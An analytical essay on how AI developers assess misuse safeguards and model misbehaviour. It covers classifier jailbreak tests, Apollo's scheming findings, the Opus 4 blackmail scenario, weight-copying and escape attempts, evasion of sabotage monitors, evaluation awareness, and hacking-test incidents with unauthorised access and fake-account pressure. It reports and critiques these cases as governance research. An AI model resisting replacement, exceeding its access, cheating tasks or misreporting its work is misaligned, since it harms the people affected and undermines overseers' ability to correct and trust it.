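| Asking questions that look harmless | Classifiers trained to recognise such attempts |

Anthropic considered the first route the most important and the other six unlikely. It expected an effective, publicly known jailbreak to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten, or about 37 to 73 days a year. Anthropic gave no calculation for this forecast.

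Anthropic didn't set a numerical limit on acceptable risk, because there are no real-world statistics to base one on. It interpreted its standard as requiring significant obstacles on the most likely routes. This is reasonable, but small risks on several routes can add up. If each of the six other routes independently had a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 26%.

The argument also relies heavily on the assumption that attackers need help for weeks. Anthropic acknowledged that a novice might get a useful plan quickly and then carry it out without the model. It provisionally left this possibility out of its main analysis, though it thought the safeguards would reduce that risk too. If a short session is enough, a jailbreak that works one day in ten is much more dangerous than Anthropic's estimate implies. Because Anthropic stated the assumption, critics can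 at least challenge it. Anthropic also promised to reassess the argument at least once a year, and to investigate and act within 30 days of learning about a change that could seriously weaken it.

### Who approves the argument

Under its current policy, Anthropic includes this kind of analysis in its Risk Reports. Its experts estimate the risk that remains from each threat after safeguards, and colleagues look for weaknesses in the reasoning. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate. They normally tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards.

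OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a Safeguards Report that matches each route to harm with safeguards, gives evidence that they work, and assesses the remaining risk. Staff must also choose how to measure each safeguard and what level it must reach. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

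Google DeepMind has moved closer to this approach since its first framework. Its 2025 revision calls for a safety case when a model reaches a Critical Capability Level, and a corporate governance body must judge the case adequate before general release.

OpenAI's procedure is the most demanding on paper because it requires a pass mark for each safeguard. But a pass mark is only useful if the company sets it before seeing the result, and OpenAI chooses its marks separately for each deployment.

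OpenAI can also relax its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm the release and judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also has to announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. The last condition prevents OpenAI from matching the least careful company, but its safeguards could still weaken each time a competitor's did.

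### How strong the classifiers are

Most of the public evidence on safeguards concerns Anthropic's classifiers. In Anthropic's tests, the first generation cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic also invited 405 people to attack an early version. In more than 3,000 hours, none of them found a universal jailbreak that produced answers about as detailed as an unprotected model's.

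A public challenge went less well. Participants had to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got answers to all eight. Each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50. That is much more effort than using a jailbreak anyone could find with a web search, but 50 hours is not much for someone willing to spend months on a weapon. Such a person might, however, be less skilled than the four, and wouldn't have the automatic grading that told participants when an answer was good enough.

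These results also came from different classifiers than the ones that protected Opus 4. The Opus 4 classifiers were smaller, covered biology instead of chemistry, and were designed to block fewer harmless requests, all of which could have affected their strength. To check, Anthropic tested them on attacks that had succeeded in an earlier bounty programme. They blocked 98.3% of these attacks, compared with 93.1% for an older system that had withstood thousands of hours of testing. But real attackers would adapt to a new defence, and replaying old attacks doesn't test for that.

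Anthropic also argued that jailbreaks often make the model's answers worse. In the public challenge, the successful answers contained about 70% as many important details as an unprotected model's. But participants had little reason to improve an answer once it passed, and on one of the eight questions their answers were slightly more detailed than the unprotected model's.

Anthropic got better evidence from a small trial of 24 people with scientific backgrounds but no biology experience. It divided them into three equal groups and asked them to plan how to acquire a virus. One group had only internet search, another had a model without safeguards, and the third had a model with safeguards and a working jailbreak for it. The jailbreak group did no better than the search-only group, even with an extra day, and the group using the model without safeguards did significantly better than both.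 The trial tested only one jailbreak, so Anthropic was right to warn against generalising from it.

In January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared an implementation of the original design with three newer ones. Here a serious weakness means an attack that answered at least six of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model:

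| Design | Attack attempts | Serious weaknesses | Per 100,000 attempts | Real requests refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.87 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.038% | 150 |
| A small classifier that passes suspicious cases to a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.88 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
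| A check of the model's internal activity, then a classifier for suspicious cases | 198,000 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The last design needs little extra computation because it reuses calculations the model makes anyway and sends only about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier.

The improvement in strength is less certain. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The true uncertainty is greater because each attacker makes many similar attempts, so the attempts were not independent.

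Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the last design in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. The bounty participants hadn't found one for the third design either, but expert attackers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. So a more capable team may still find a universal jailbreak when bounty participants don't.

This matters more now that Anthropic plans to use protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against novel weapons, where the attackers would be well-funded teams. Ten people working full-time could put in 1,736 hours in about a month. Anthropic aims to make its internal red-teaming better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its established bounty programmes combined, which would help if it succeeds.

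### The cost to legitimate users

The first classifiers added 23.7% to computing costs and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests, or about one in 260. A later version, which Anthropic tested on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, added roughly 1% to computing costs and refused one request in 2,000.

An average like this doesn't show who gets refused. If biology research made up 0.5% of requests and received all the refusals, one in ten of those requests would fail. Some evidence suggests that refusals do fall more heavily on biologists. Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic found that its classifiers blocked the question or answer for 72.3% of a set of virology problems. It presented this as evidence of good coverage, but the set's creators had left out clearly hazardous information, so many of the blocked questions could be ones a working virologist needs to ask. In the rapid-response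 experiment, retraining also raised the rate of wrongful blocks on a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Each round of retraining can therefore make the model slightly less useful to scientists unless the developer also trains the classifier on more harmless examples.

Vetted access is meant to reduce how much legitimate work the classifiers block. An organisation with a legitimate need can apply to Anthropic for an exemption from some of the classifiers. Staff check that the organisation is genuine, has basic security and has followed the usage policy. Anthropic continues to monitor exempt users and can turn the classifiers back on. These exemptions let Anthropic block more of a risky subject for the public without stopping all research on it.

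But the exemption is one of the seven routes to harm, because an attacker could deceive the vetters or steal an approved user's credentials. Anthropic's 2025 system was also for organisations it already had a relationship with. A large laboratory can meet that condition much more easily than a student or independent researcher, who may be just as trustworthy.

Hacking makes the problem harder because defenders and attackers look for the same flaws. A classifier often can't tell from a request whether the user wants to repair a system or break into it, so the developer has to rely more on knowing who the user is. When OpenAI released its Astra model in September 2026, it restricted access to the model's most powerful hacking abilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company acknowledged that this would also block some legitimate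 security work by agencies and businesses.

### Safeguards during development

Astra also needed safeguards before its release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that by 1 September the company had concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level, which it had previously been unable to rule out. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, because the model might attack systems from inside the company or someone might steal it before launch. In April 2025, OpenAI had not yet decided what those safeguards would be, and had said it would halt further development of a Critical model until it had decided.

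OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the measures the company introduced that August. OpenAI ran code written by its models in more isolated environments and arranged its networks so that a single break-in would not give access to the internet. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

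OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. The figure for Anthropic's latest classifiers is roughly 1%, but the two are not directly comparable. Anthropic's classifiers look for a narrow set of weapons-related answers, while OpenAI's investigators have to follow everything an agent does over a long task.

The new measures were partly a response to a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later tested the safeguards that its public products had at the time of the incident and believed they would have prevented it. But OpenAI had not applied its monitoring to all research that used tools. A developer's safety argument therefore has to cover every place where the model runs, including internal systems.

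OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the release's protections against harmful hacking as significantly stronger, and Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) also lists encryption of the model's saved versions. OpenAI had to work out these safeguards when it already had a model that needed them, so it had less time to test them and a commercial reason to find them sufficient.

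### Models that anyone can download

Almost all these measures depend on the developer running the model on computers it controls. If the developer publishes the weights, it can't monitor or filter users' requests, withdraw an exemption, or fix a weakness in copies users already have. Protecting that model's weights from theft also becomes pointless.

Anthropic argues that an attacker needs a jailbreak, an exemption or stolen weights to get around its safeguards. If the weights are published, the attacker needs none of these. Users can then undo refusal training, so it helps only against casual misuse. Anthropic noted in 2025 that meeting the ASL-3 red-teaming requirement might be difficult or impossible if it released a model's weights or let untrusted users retrain the model without moderation.

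A developer that publishes a model's weights has to argue that the model wouldn't give dangerous help even after an attacker had modified it. That makes capability tests much more important. OpenAI's framework suggests that testers retrain a model when they assess it for a release of its weights, since attackers could do the same. Even if OpenAI has already approved a model for use on its own servers, publishing the weights can require new reports on its capabilities and safeguards.

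Even thorough tests may underestimate what a model can do, because people keep finding ways to get more out of it. OpenAI treats the result of any one-time test as a lower limit on a model's abilities. A company that discovers a new danger in a hosted model can add safeguards or withdraw the model, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded. The company should therefore leave a larger safety margin before publishing weights.

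Publishing a model's weights has benefits, since researchers can study and adapt the model without the developer's permission. The added risk may be small if the weights of an equally capable model are already public. But a developer can't use strong classifiers to justify publishing the weights of a model that would be dangerous without them.

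## Deciding when tests show deceptive or harmful behaviour

Classifiers and access checks do little when a model itself deceives people or ignores instructions. In May 2025, no framework set a maximum rate of deception for release, so developers had to base their decisions on the context in which the behaviour appeared, how much harm it could do, and whether the model was capable enough to carry it out.

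It is hard to set a limit on deceptive or harmful behaviour. A capability test measures the best a model can do, so a single real success shows that the ability exists. A behaviour test measures how often a model does something in situations that testers chose. Suppose a model blackmails someone in 84% of runs of one scenario and never does so in 99 others. Its blackmail rate is 84% in that scenario but 0.84% averaged across all 100, and neither number predicts how often the model would blackmail real users. A developer could also get below almost any limit by adding scenarios where the model is unlikely to misbehave.

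### How Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4

Anthropic carried out its first broad alignment assessment on Claude Opus 4. Much of the evidence came from an AI auditor, a version of Claude that posed as a user and tried to provoke bad behaviour. Staff gave the auditor 207 starting instructions. It could invent tools and documents for Opus 4 to use, and rewind a conversation to try another approach. A second model then scored each conversation on ten traits, such as deception and self-preservation. Anthropic collected 414 of these conversations with the final model. It also asked employees to spend at least an hour each looking for surprising behaviour in Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, which produced more than 100 formal reports.

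Anthropic cautioned that the absolute scores depended on its largely arbitrary choice of instructions, and that comparisons between models were more informative. The assessment could therefore show whether Opus 4 behaved worse than earlier models, but not whether its behaviour was acceptable.

### Obedience to harmful instructions

Anthropic was most concerned about early snapshots following harmful instructions in the system prompt, which a business building on the model puts at the start of each conversation. In one simulation, the system prompt cast the model as a shopping assistant for black markets. Snapshots ordered fentanyl and stolen identities, and searched at length for weapons-grade nuclear material. In other simulations, they gave advice on terrorist attacks against infrastructure.

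While investigating, Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset containing harmful system prompts. It restored the dataset, but didn't think the omission was the only cause, and had to make several other changes to the training.

Anthropic then retested the model, in one test using a system prompt that told it to help a medical advice app sell sham products. Early snapshots almost always complied, while the final model complied much less often, at the same rate as earlier Claude models. The remaining failures were very rare and usually also required a prefill, in which the user writes the beginning of the model's answer and the model continues it.

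This repair is the best documented in the assessment, because Anthropic found at least part of the cause and reran a test the model had failed. However, Anthropic did both the repair and the retesting itself.

### Apollo Research's advice

Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, to look for problems its own staff might have missed. Apollo received an early snapshot that still had the obedience problem and tested it for scheming, covertly pursuing a goal against the wishes of the people in charge. In a typical test, the model is given a goal, learns that its operators want something else, and has an opportunity to achieve its goal by deceiving them.

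Apollo found that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. In the most extreme run, the model tried to protect a company's animal welfare strategy. It forged a binding legal commitment with fake signatures, drafted a press release announcing it, hid copies of a model file, and wrote scripts to restore its work if anyone deleted it. The plan would probably have failed, partly because the model set up the scripts incorrectly.

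The snapshot schemed so often when deception was useful that Apollo advised against deploying it "either internally or externally", even though Apollo did not think its scheming could cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic published this advice in the system card and largely agreed with the findings, which matched what its own staff had seen. It attributed most of the scheming to the obedience problem, because most of Apollo's system prompts told the model to pursue its goal at any cost. The tests also had artificial details, such as a company called "SocialMedia Co.", so it was hard to know how the model would behave in practice. Anthropic still called the increase in scheming over Sonnet 3.7 highly concerning.

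After retraining the model, Anthropic released it without results from Apollo's tests on the final version. Anthropic believed the model now behaved roughly like others already in use, mainly because of how it behaved in similar scenarios in the company's own audits.

### Whether Apollo should have tested the final model

In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, one contributor called it a strange choice to hire Apollo Research, receive advice like this and then not bring Apollo back for the final tests. Anthropic did not bring Apollo back before the release, but Apollo tested the released model and published the results in *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* on 19 June 2025, four weeks after the launch.

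Apollo used two main settings. In the first, it gave the model a goal, except in one task where it gave none. The released model schemed about half as often as the snapshot, a statistically significant improvement, but still more often than any Sonnet model. In the second setting, Apollo also told the model that nothing but the goal mattered. The released model did better than the snapshot on four tasks and worse on three, with no significant change overall.

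These results only partly support Anthropic's account. If obedience to the system prompt had caused most of the scheming, correcting that obedience should have reduced scheming most in the tests with the strongest system prompt instructions, but scheming did not change significantly in those tests. One possible reason is that Anthropic's retraining targeted openly harmful instructions, whereas the goals in Apollo's tests were often benign, such as promoting renewable energy.

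There is still a good case for Anthropic's decision. Apollo Research had tested a version with a known defect that Anthropic then mostly fixed. Apollo later described its advice as a "soft recommendation" not to deploy that snapshot before further investigation and safety training, and Anthropic had done both. Apollo also hadn't known how Anthropic trained the model or what safeguards it planned, and it remained unsure whether the advice had been too cautious. It now thinks it should have warned that everyday users were likely to experience some deception, and should have recommended finding the cause, especially of the scheming that happened without strong prompting.

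Anthropic was probably right to release the model, since even the worse snapshot seemed incapable of causing a catastrophe. But it should have asked Apollo to repeat the tests first, because when a developer says it has fixed a problem that an outsider found, the most convincing evidence is the same outsider's test of the fixed model. Apollo needed at most four weeks to test the released model and publish the results, which differed from what Anthropic's explanation implied.

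### The blackmail test

Anthropic's best-known finding came from a scenario it wrote itself. Opus 4 acted as an assistant at a fictional company and had access to emails implying that the company would soon replace it with a new AI system, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an extramarital affair. The system prompt told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

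Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer stopped the replacement. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails said that the new system shared its values and was more capable. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the new system had different values. Earlier Claude models had also resorted to blackmail, but less often.

Anthropic designed the scenario so that Opus 4 could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. When it had other options, Opus 4 strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. The 84% blackmail rate applies to this carefully constructed scenario, so Anthropic could report it and also describe such extreme actions as rare and difficult to provoke.

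The result shows that training had not given the model a reliable inhibition against blackmail. It is much weaker evidence about how often blackmail would happen in practice, though the scenario's elements are plausible, since companies do let AI agents read email and do replace those agents. Anthropic was also reassured that the model almost always acted openly. Openness makes the behaviour easier for a developer to detect, but it does little to reduce the harm to the person being blackmailed.

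Anthropic did not report any retraining aimed specifically at blackmail, so the tendency was still there when it released the model. Several other problems also remained to some degree:

| Behaviour | What Anthropic did | What remained at release |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing an escape from Anthropic's servers that the model believes it has already begun | Added targeted training very late | Largely still present |
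| Starting such an escape by copying its own weights | Reported no specific change | A few cases in extreme scenarios, such as imminent retraining for a militia |
| Taking drastic action over users' wrongdoing, such as emailing regulators and journalists | Advised users to be careful with instructions like "take initiative" | More common than in earlier models |
| Imitating the deceptive AI in an Anthropic experiment, after training on about 150,000 transcripts from it | Trained the model on answers based on Sonnet 3.7's behaviour | Mostly gone |
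| Continuing a harmful answer that the user has begun | Added targeted training | Slightly worse than in earlier models |

### Why Anthropic accepted the remaining risk

Anthropic concluded that these problems did not pose a major new risk. It had found no consistent hidden goal behind them, the model generally preferred safe behaviour, and it was bad at carrying out harmful plans. Anthropic also thought its security was good enough to stop a model of this ability from escaping.

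The evidence that Opus 4 was bad at sabotage was fairly strong. In one test, the model had to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without a monitoring model flagging it as suspicious. When the monitor could read its reasoning, Opus 4 never succeeded, compared with 12% of attempts for Sonnet 3.7. When the monitor couldn't read the reasoning, Opus 4 succeeded in 19% of attempts and Sonnet 3.7 in 25%. In one run, where Opus 4 had to leak one secret access key while scheduling meetings, it emailed the key unencrypted to an outsider and included four other keys.

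An argument like this works only until models become better at sabotage. It also relies on testers being able to see what the model is doing. Anthropic (2025) later acknowledged in its pilot sabotage risk report that its training had probably discouraged Opus 4 from revealing harmful information in its written reasoning. Staff had misunderstood each other about this, and the problem became clear only when METR asked questions. Reassuring reasoning was therefore weaker evidence than Anthropic had believed when it released the model. The report's "very low" risk rating also depended on the model being unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes.

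Further internal tests after the release mostly supported the original assessment. The most worrying new finding was that Opus 4 could come to encourage users' serious delusions. Anthropic's pre-release tests had looked good because the model tended to challenge such beliefs early on, but it became less reliable in longer conversations where a simulated user kept insisting. This problem has little to do with sabotage, but it could affect far more people than the blackmail scenario would. Anthropic responded by changing the system prompt and the training of later models.

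### Models that suspect a test

All these tests are less useful if a model recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behaves better as a result. The model may have learned during training what sort of answer graders reward, so it can do this without a secret plan.

Opus 4 rarely said that it suspected it was being tested. An automated search found comments suggesting this in 5 of the 414 audit conversations, or about 1.2%. Anthropic later used a different measure and gave a figure of about 5% for the same audits. Sonnet 4 made such comments in 18 conversations. It also seemed better behaved than Opus 4 on most of the tests that Anthropic ran on both, and its greater suspicion might partly explain this.

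Counting a model's comments about being tested misses cases where it detects a test without mentioning it. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) examined the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta. A simple statistical classifier could use that activity to distinguish test prompts from real ones, which suggests that the model represented the difference internally.

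In a more practical test, Anthropic had Opus 4 play a game of up to 5,000 rounds in which it had to insert a harmful "backdoor" at least once, but never in a round that an auditor would check. The auditor checked only rounds whose messages came from tests rather than real users. Without writing out any reasoning, Opus 4 won 75.3% of games, while Sonnet 3.7 won 6.3%. The test messages were easy to recognise, but so are many of the tests that developers use.

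Suppose a model always behaves well when it suspects it is being tested. If it suspects this in a fraction *a* of its tests and misbehaves in a fraction *m* of all tests, then it misbehaves in *m*/(1 − *a*) of the tests it doesn't suspect. For a model that misbehaves in 3% of all tests, that rate is about 5% if it suspects 43% of them, which may not change a release decision. If it suspects 90% of them, the rate is 30%.

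In the worst case, a model behaves well only when it suspects a test. But it may behave just as well when it suspects nothing, and a model that suspects tests everywhere may also be careful with real users. Suspicion can also make behaviour worse if the model treats real people and systems as part of an exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the test environment.

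Developers can measure how signs of a test affect a model's behaviour by running the same task with and without them. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports this comparison for a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2's drop is large enough to take seriously, although peralice calls the result very tentative because the experiment took a couple of days and covers one environment.

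Outside testers have run into the same problem. *Scheming research*, Apollo Research's list of findings on each model, reports that a snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed strong evaluation awareness and signs of deliberate underperformance in September 2025. In February 2026, Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. According to *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, evaluation awareness was one of its reasons. In May 2026, Apollo found a higher rate of evaluation awareness in Meta's Muse Spark than it had observed in any earlier model.

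Bad behaviour in such tests is now much more informative than good behaviour, but the tests still have some use. In July, Apollo was still able to report no evidence that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk than the models used for comparison.

### Claude Mythos 5.2

In April 2026, Anthropic judged the overall alignment risk from its Mythos Preview model to be very low, but higher than for previous models. In June, it also rated the risk from Mythos 5 as very low, although its tests had found that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic also had evidence from the model's internal activity that it recognised these actions as transgressions.

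The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, then saw similar behaviour outside a simulation. For a hacking exercise, it deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and switched off the model's usual hacking safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations. It used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

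In August, Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low", explaining that it was less certain after the incidents in hacking tests. Anthropic was right to change the rating, but the change also shows that its earlier assessment was too confident. It kept the rating at "low" for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in September, and for Mythos 5.2 at its release on 9 November.

Fable 5.2, the public version of the same model, did well in some tests. On a benchmark of tasks that tempt models to cheat, peralice found that it cheated in about 10% of runs on average, while the next best model, Opus 5.5, cheated in about 30%. In some of the runs where Fable 5.2 cheated, it also misdescribed its solutions, so peralice at first mistook the cheating for grading errors.

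But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledges that such awareness affects its confidence in a model's safety. When the company examined the model's internal activity, it found signs in 43% of audit transcripts that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a substantive choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company offered little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Without that estimate, readers can't tell how far to trust the model's good test results, such as the drop in cheating from about 30% to about 10%.

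According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI already disagreed before Mythos 5.2 came out about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they noticed they were being tested. Both agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested.

The "low" rating therefore can't rest on good test behaviour alone. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which the later ratings build on, argues that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that monitoring and other controls would probably prevent a catastrophe if some misalignment existed. It lists evaluation awareness as one limitation of this argument. The parts about monitoring and security matter most here because they could still hold if the behavioural tests were misleading.

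Developers can also check records of what models have already done. After the hacking incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged. The review found the four known incidents and nothing else as serious. Most of these transcripts came from testing and training, so they are weaker evidence about ordinary use.

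Mowshowitz tentatively agreed that the misalignment risk from Mythos 5.2 remained low, but thought that such ratings are ultimately based on "vibes". The rating seems plausible, but the model often suspects it is being tested, and Anthropic has not said what result would have led to a higher one.

### Whether frameworks now limit behaviour

No major developer's framework appears to set a maximum rate of deception or sabotage. Anthropic's comes closest with its threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, but this threshold commits the company only to analyse and report the risk, not to withhold a model that misbehaves too often. OpenAI and Google DeepMind built their frameworks mainly around capabilities.

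Bad behaviour can stop a release even if the developer has set no numerical limit for it, as it did when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. The decision then depends on what the company's leaders think of the evidence at the time.

A single maximum rate of deceptive or harmful behaviour in tests would probably be a mistake, because it would reward developers for choosing easy scenarios and for training that teaches models to recognise tests. Rules about procedure look more promising. If an outside tester advises against deploying a model, a framework could require the same tester to examine the final version before release. It could also require developers to measure how much a model's behaviour changes when it identifies a situation as a test, and to publish the result. Anthropic would have failed the first requirement with Opus 4 and, on cheema's account, the second with Mythos 5.2.

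## Getting outside review

Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to deploy an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, but it couldn't make the company follow the advice or send it the final model to test. In most outside reviews, the developer decides what the reviewers see and what to do about their findings, so the value of a review depends heavily on its terms.

### Four kinds of review

| Kind | What reviewers see | When | Who pays | What they may publish | If they object |
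|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted tests | A version of the model, with some background | Usually before release | Often the developer; donors in METR's case | Whatever the agreement allows; the system card often has a summary | The developer can release the model anyway |
| Government tests | The model, sometimes with its safeguards off | Before or after release | Taxpayers | Whatever the government considers safe to publish | The developer can usually release the model anyway |
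| Review of a written risk assessment | The developer's report with few or no redactions, internal documents, and answers from staff | Often after the models are in use | Donors in METR's case | Their opinion of the report, without confidential details | The developer can revise the report or disagree |
| Embedded evaluation | Internal data, tools and staff, almost as an employee would | Over weeks or months | Donors in METR's case, with free computing from the developer | Their conclusions, and the evidence the developer doesn't redact | They can publish the objection, but the developer still decides |

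Contracted tests are the easiest to arrange. Testers run tasks that the developer's staff may not have thought of, and can use the same tasks on several companies' models. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its work, summarises its pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. But testers who see only the model have to guess about everything around it, as Apollo did about the safeguards for Opus 4.

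Outsiders can also review a developer's test methods. METR did this for gpt-oss, the models whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025, and later reported its recommendations and OpenAI's response. Such criticism has to come early, because finding a flaw in an experiment is of little use once people have downloaded the weights.

The main government testers are Britain's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. Governments can test for dangers, such as nuclear ones, that they couldn't safely explain to a company, but this secrecy makes it hard for the public to check the results. Developers have mostly taken part voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give the US institute access to major new models before and after release, but the agreements did not let it block a release.

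Outside reviewers of a written risk assessment look for gaps in the developer's argument that its models are safe enough. METR first did such a review for Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage, using existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. For its review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR received a copy with five passages missing from the public version.

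Outside review is a good way to find bad reasoning, but reviewers have to take many of the facts on trust. METR acknowledged after the pilot that its practices would not be robust against a developer trying to game the review. Embedded evaluators are harder to mislead because they can come across evidence that nobody thought to show them, but they also learn more that they can't publish.

### When Anthropic's policy requires a review

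Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Section 3.6 of its current policy requires an outside review of the report if both of these conditions hold:

- The report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses the automated-research threshold.
- The public version omits so much that a reader couldn't meaningfully judge whether to agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can make this finding.

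When Anthropic introduced Risk Reports in February 2026, only these conditions required a review. Williams and Freund called them narrow and thought that in the meantime Anthropic would in effect be "grading its own homework".

On 29 April, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request a review of all or part of any Risk Report and to approve or reject the company's choice of reviewers, and promised to brief the Trust regularly. This is a substantial improvement, because the Trust can now ask for a review without waiting for a model to cross a threshold. But the power only helps if the Trust uses it. Mowshowitz pointed out that the Trust had not requested a review of the August 2026 Risk Report, and thought it should at least do so next time. METR reviewed two sections of that report anyway.

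Anthropic's announcement in November that it had met the automated-research threshold doesn't clearly trigger the mandatory review. The rule applies to a model that crosses the threshold, but the announcement was based on expected progress, so a company could meet the threshold without having a model that requires review. However, Anthropic's plan for the threshold separately includes outside review of its Risk Reports by at least one expert, disinterested party. The next report is due by February 2027, and publishing it without outside review would be hard to justify.

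Anthropic requires outside reviewers to know a lot about testing for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, including how such tests can mislead. They must also have reasons to be candid. Anthropic would consider a team unsuitable, for example, if its revenue, reputation and success depended entirely on work for Anthropic and similar companies. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their managers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their managers also can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works there.

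Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Anthropic can redact their copy only to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. It asks them to assess the evidence and reasoning, say where they disagree, recommend ways to reduce the risk, and judge whether the public redactions are reasonable. They can't publish confidential information, such as a model's size or cost, but they are free to criticise the report and Anthropic's conduct during the review.

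The weakest part of these rules is the timing. Reviewers receive a Risk Report only after Anthropic's executives have approved it. Anthropic hopes reviews will be finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, but doesn't yet require this. Risk Reports are also scheduled separately from model releases, so Anthropic can release a new model while reviewers are still assessing the report on the previous one.

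Some outside reviews have come out after the developer had moved on to newer models. METR published its review of the February report's section on automated research on 8 May, a month after Anthropic assessed the much more capable Mythos Preview. METR's reviews of the August report, which covered models as of mid-July, came out on 20 October and 5 November. By then Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1.

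If the reviewers object, Anthropic doesn't have to change its plans or even reply. It wants their judgement to "carry significant weight" with the public and its employees, so an objection puts pressure on the company only if those people care about it.

### Where METR agreed and disagreed

METR has usually criticized Anthropic's reasoning more than its conclusions about risk. During the pilot review, METR's questions exposed the misunderstanding about Opus 4's training. This is a good example of what an outsider can contribute, because nobody had been hiding the problem.

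METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report, first the version of 11 February and then one it received on 3 March. It expected the public report to come to resemble the second version. METR published both assessments and explained how they differed. Readers who saw only the final report would otherwise not know which parts had changed during the review.

METR's sharpest criticism came in May, when it rejected Anthropic's argument about the risk from automated research. METR (2026) thought the survey of 16 employees gave little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse and their framing was poor. Even if Anthropic had chosen the 16 people at random and all of them had answered "no" to a question, up to 17% of their colleagues could have answered "yes", at 95% confidence.

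People also misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. For its updated review, METR judged the argument using a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, as well as the public text.

METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. Six months later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold because its models had accelerated research, although they still could not replace its researchers.

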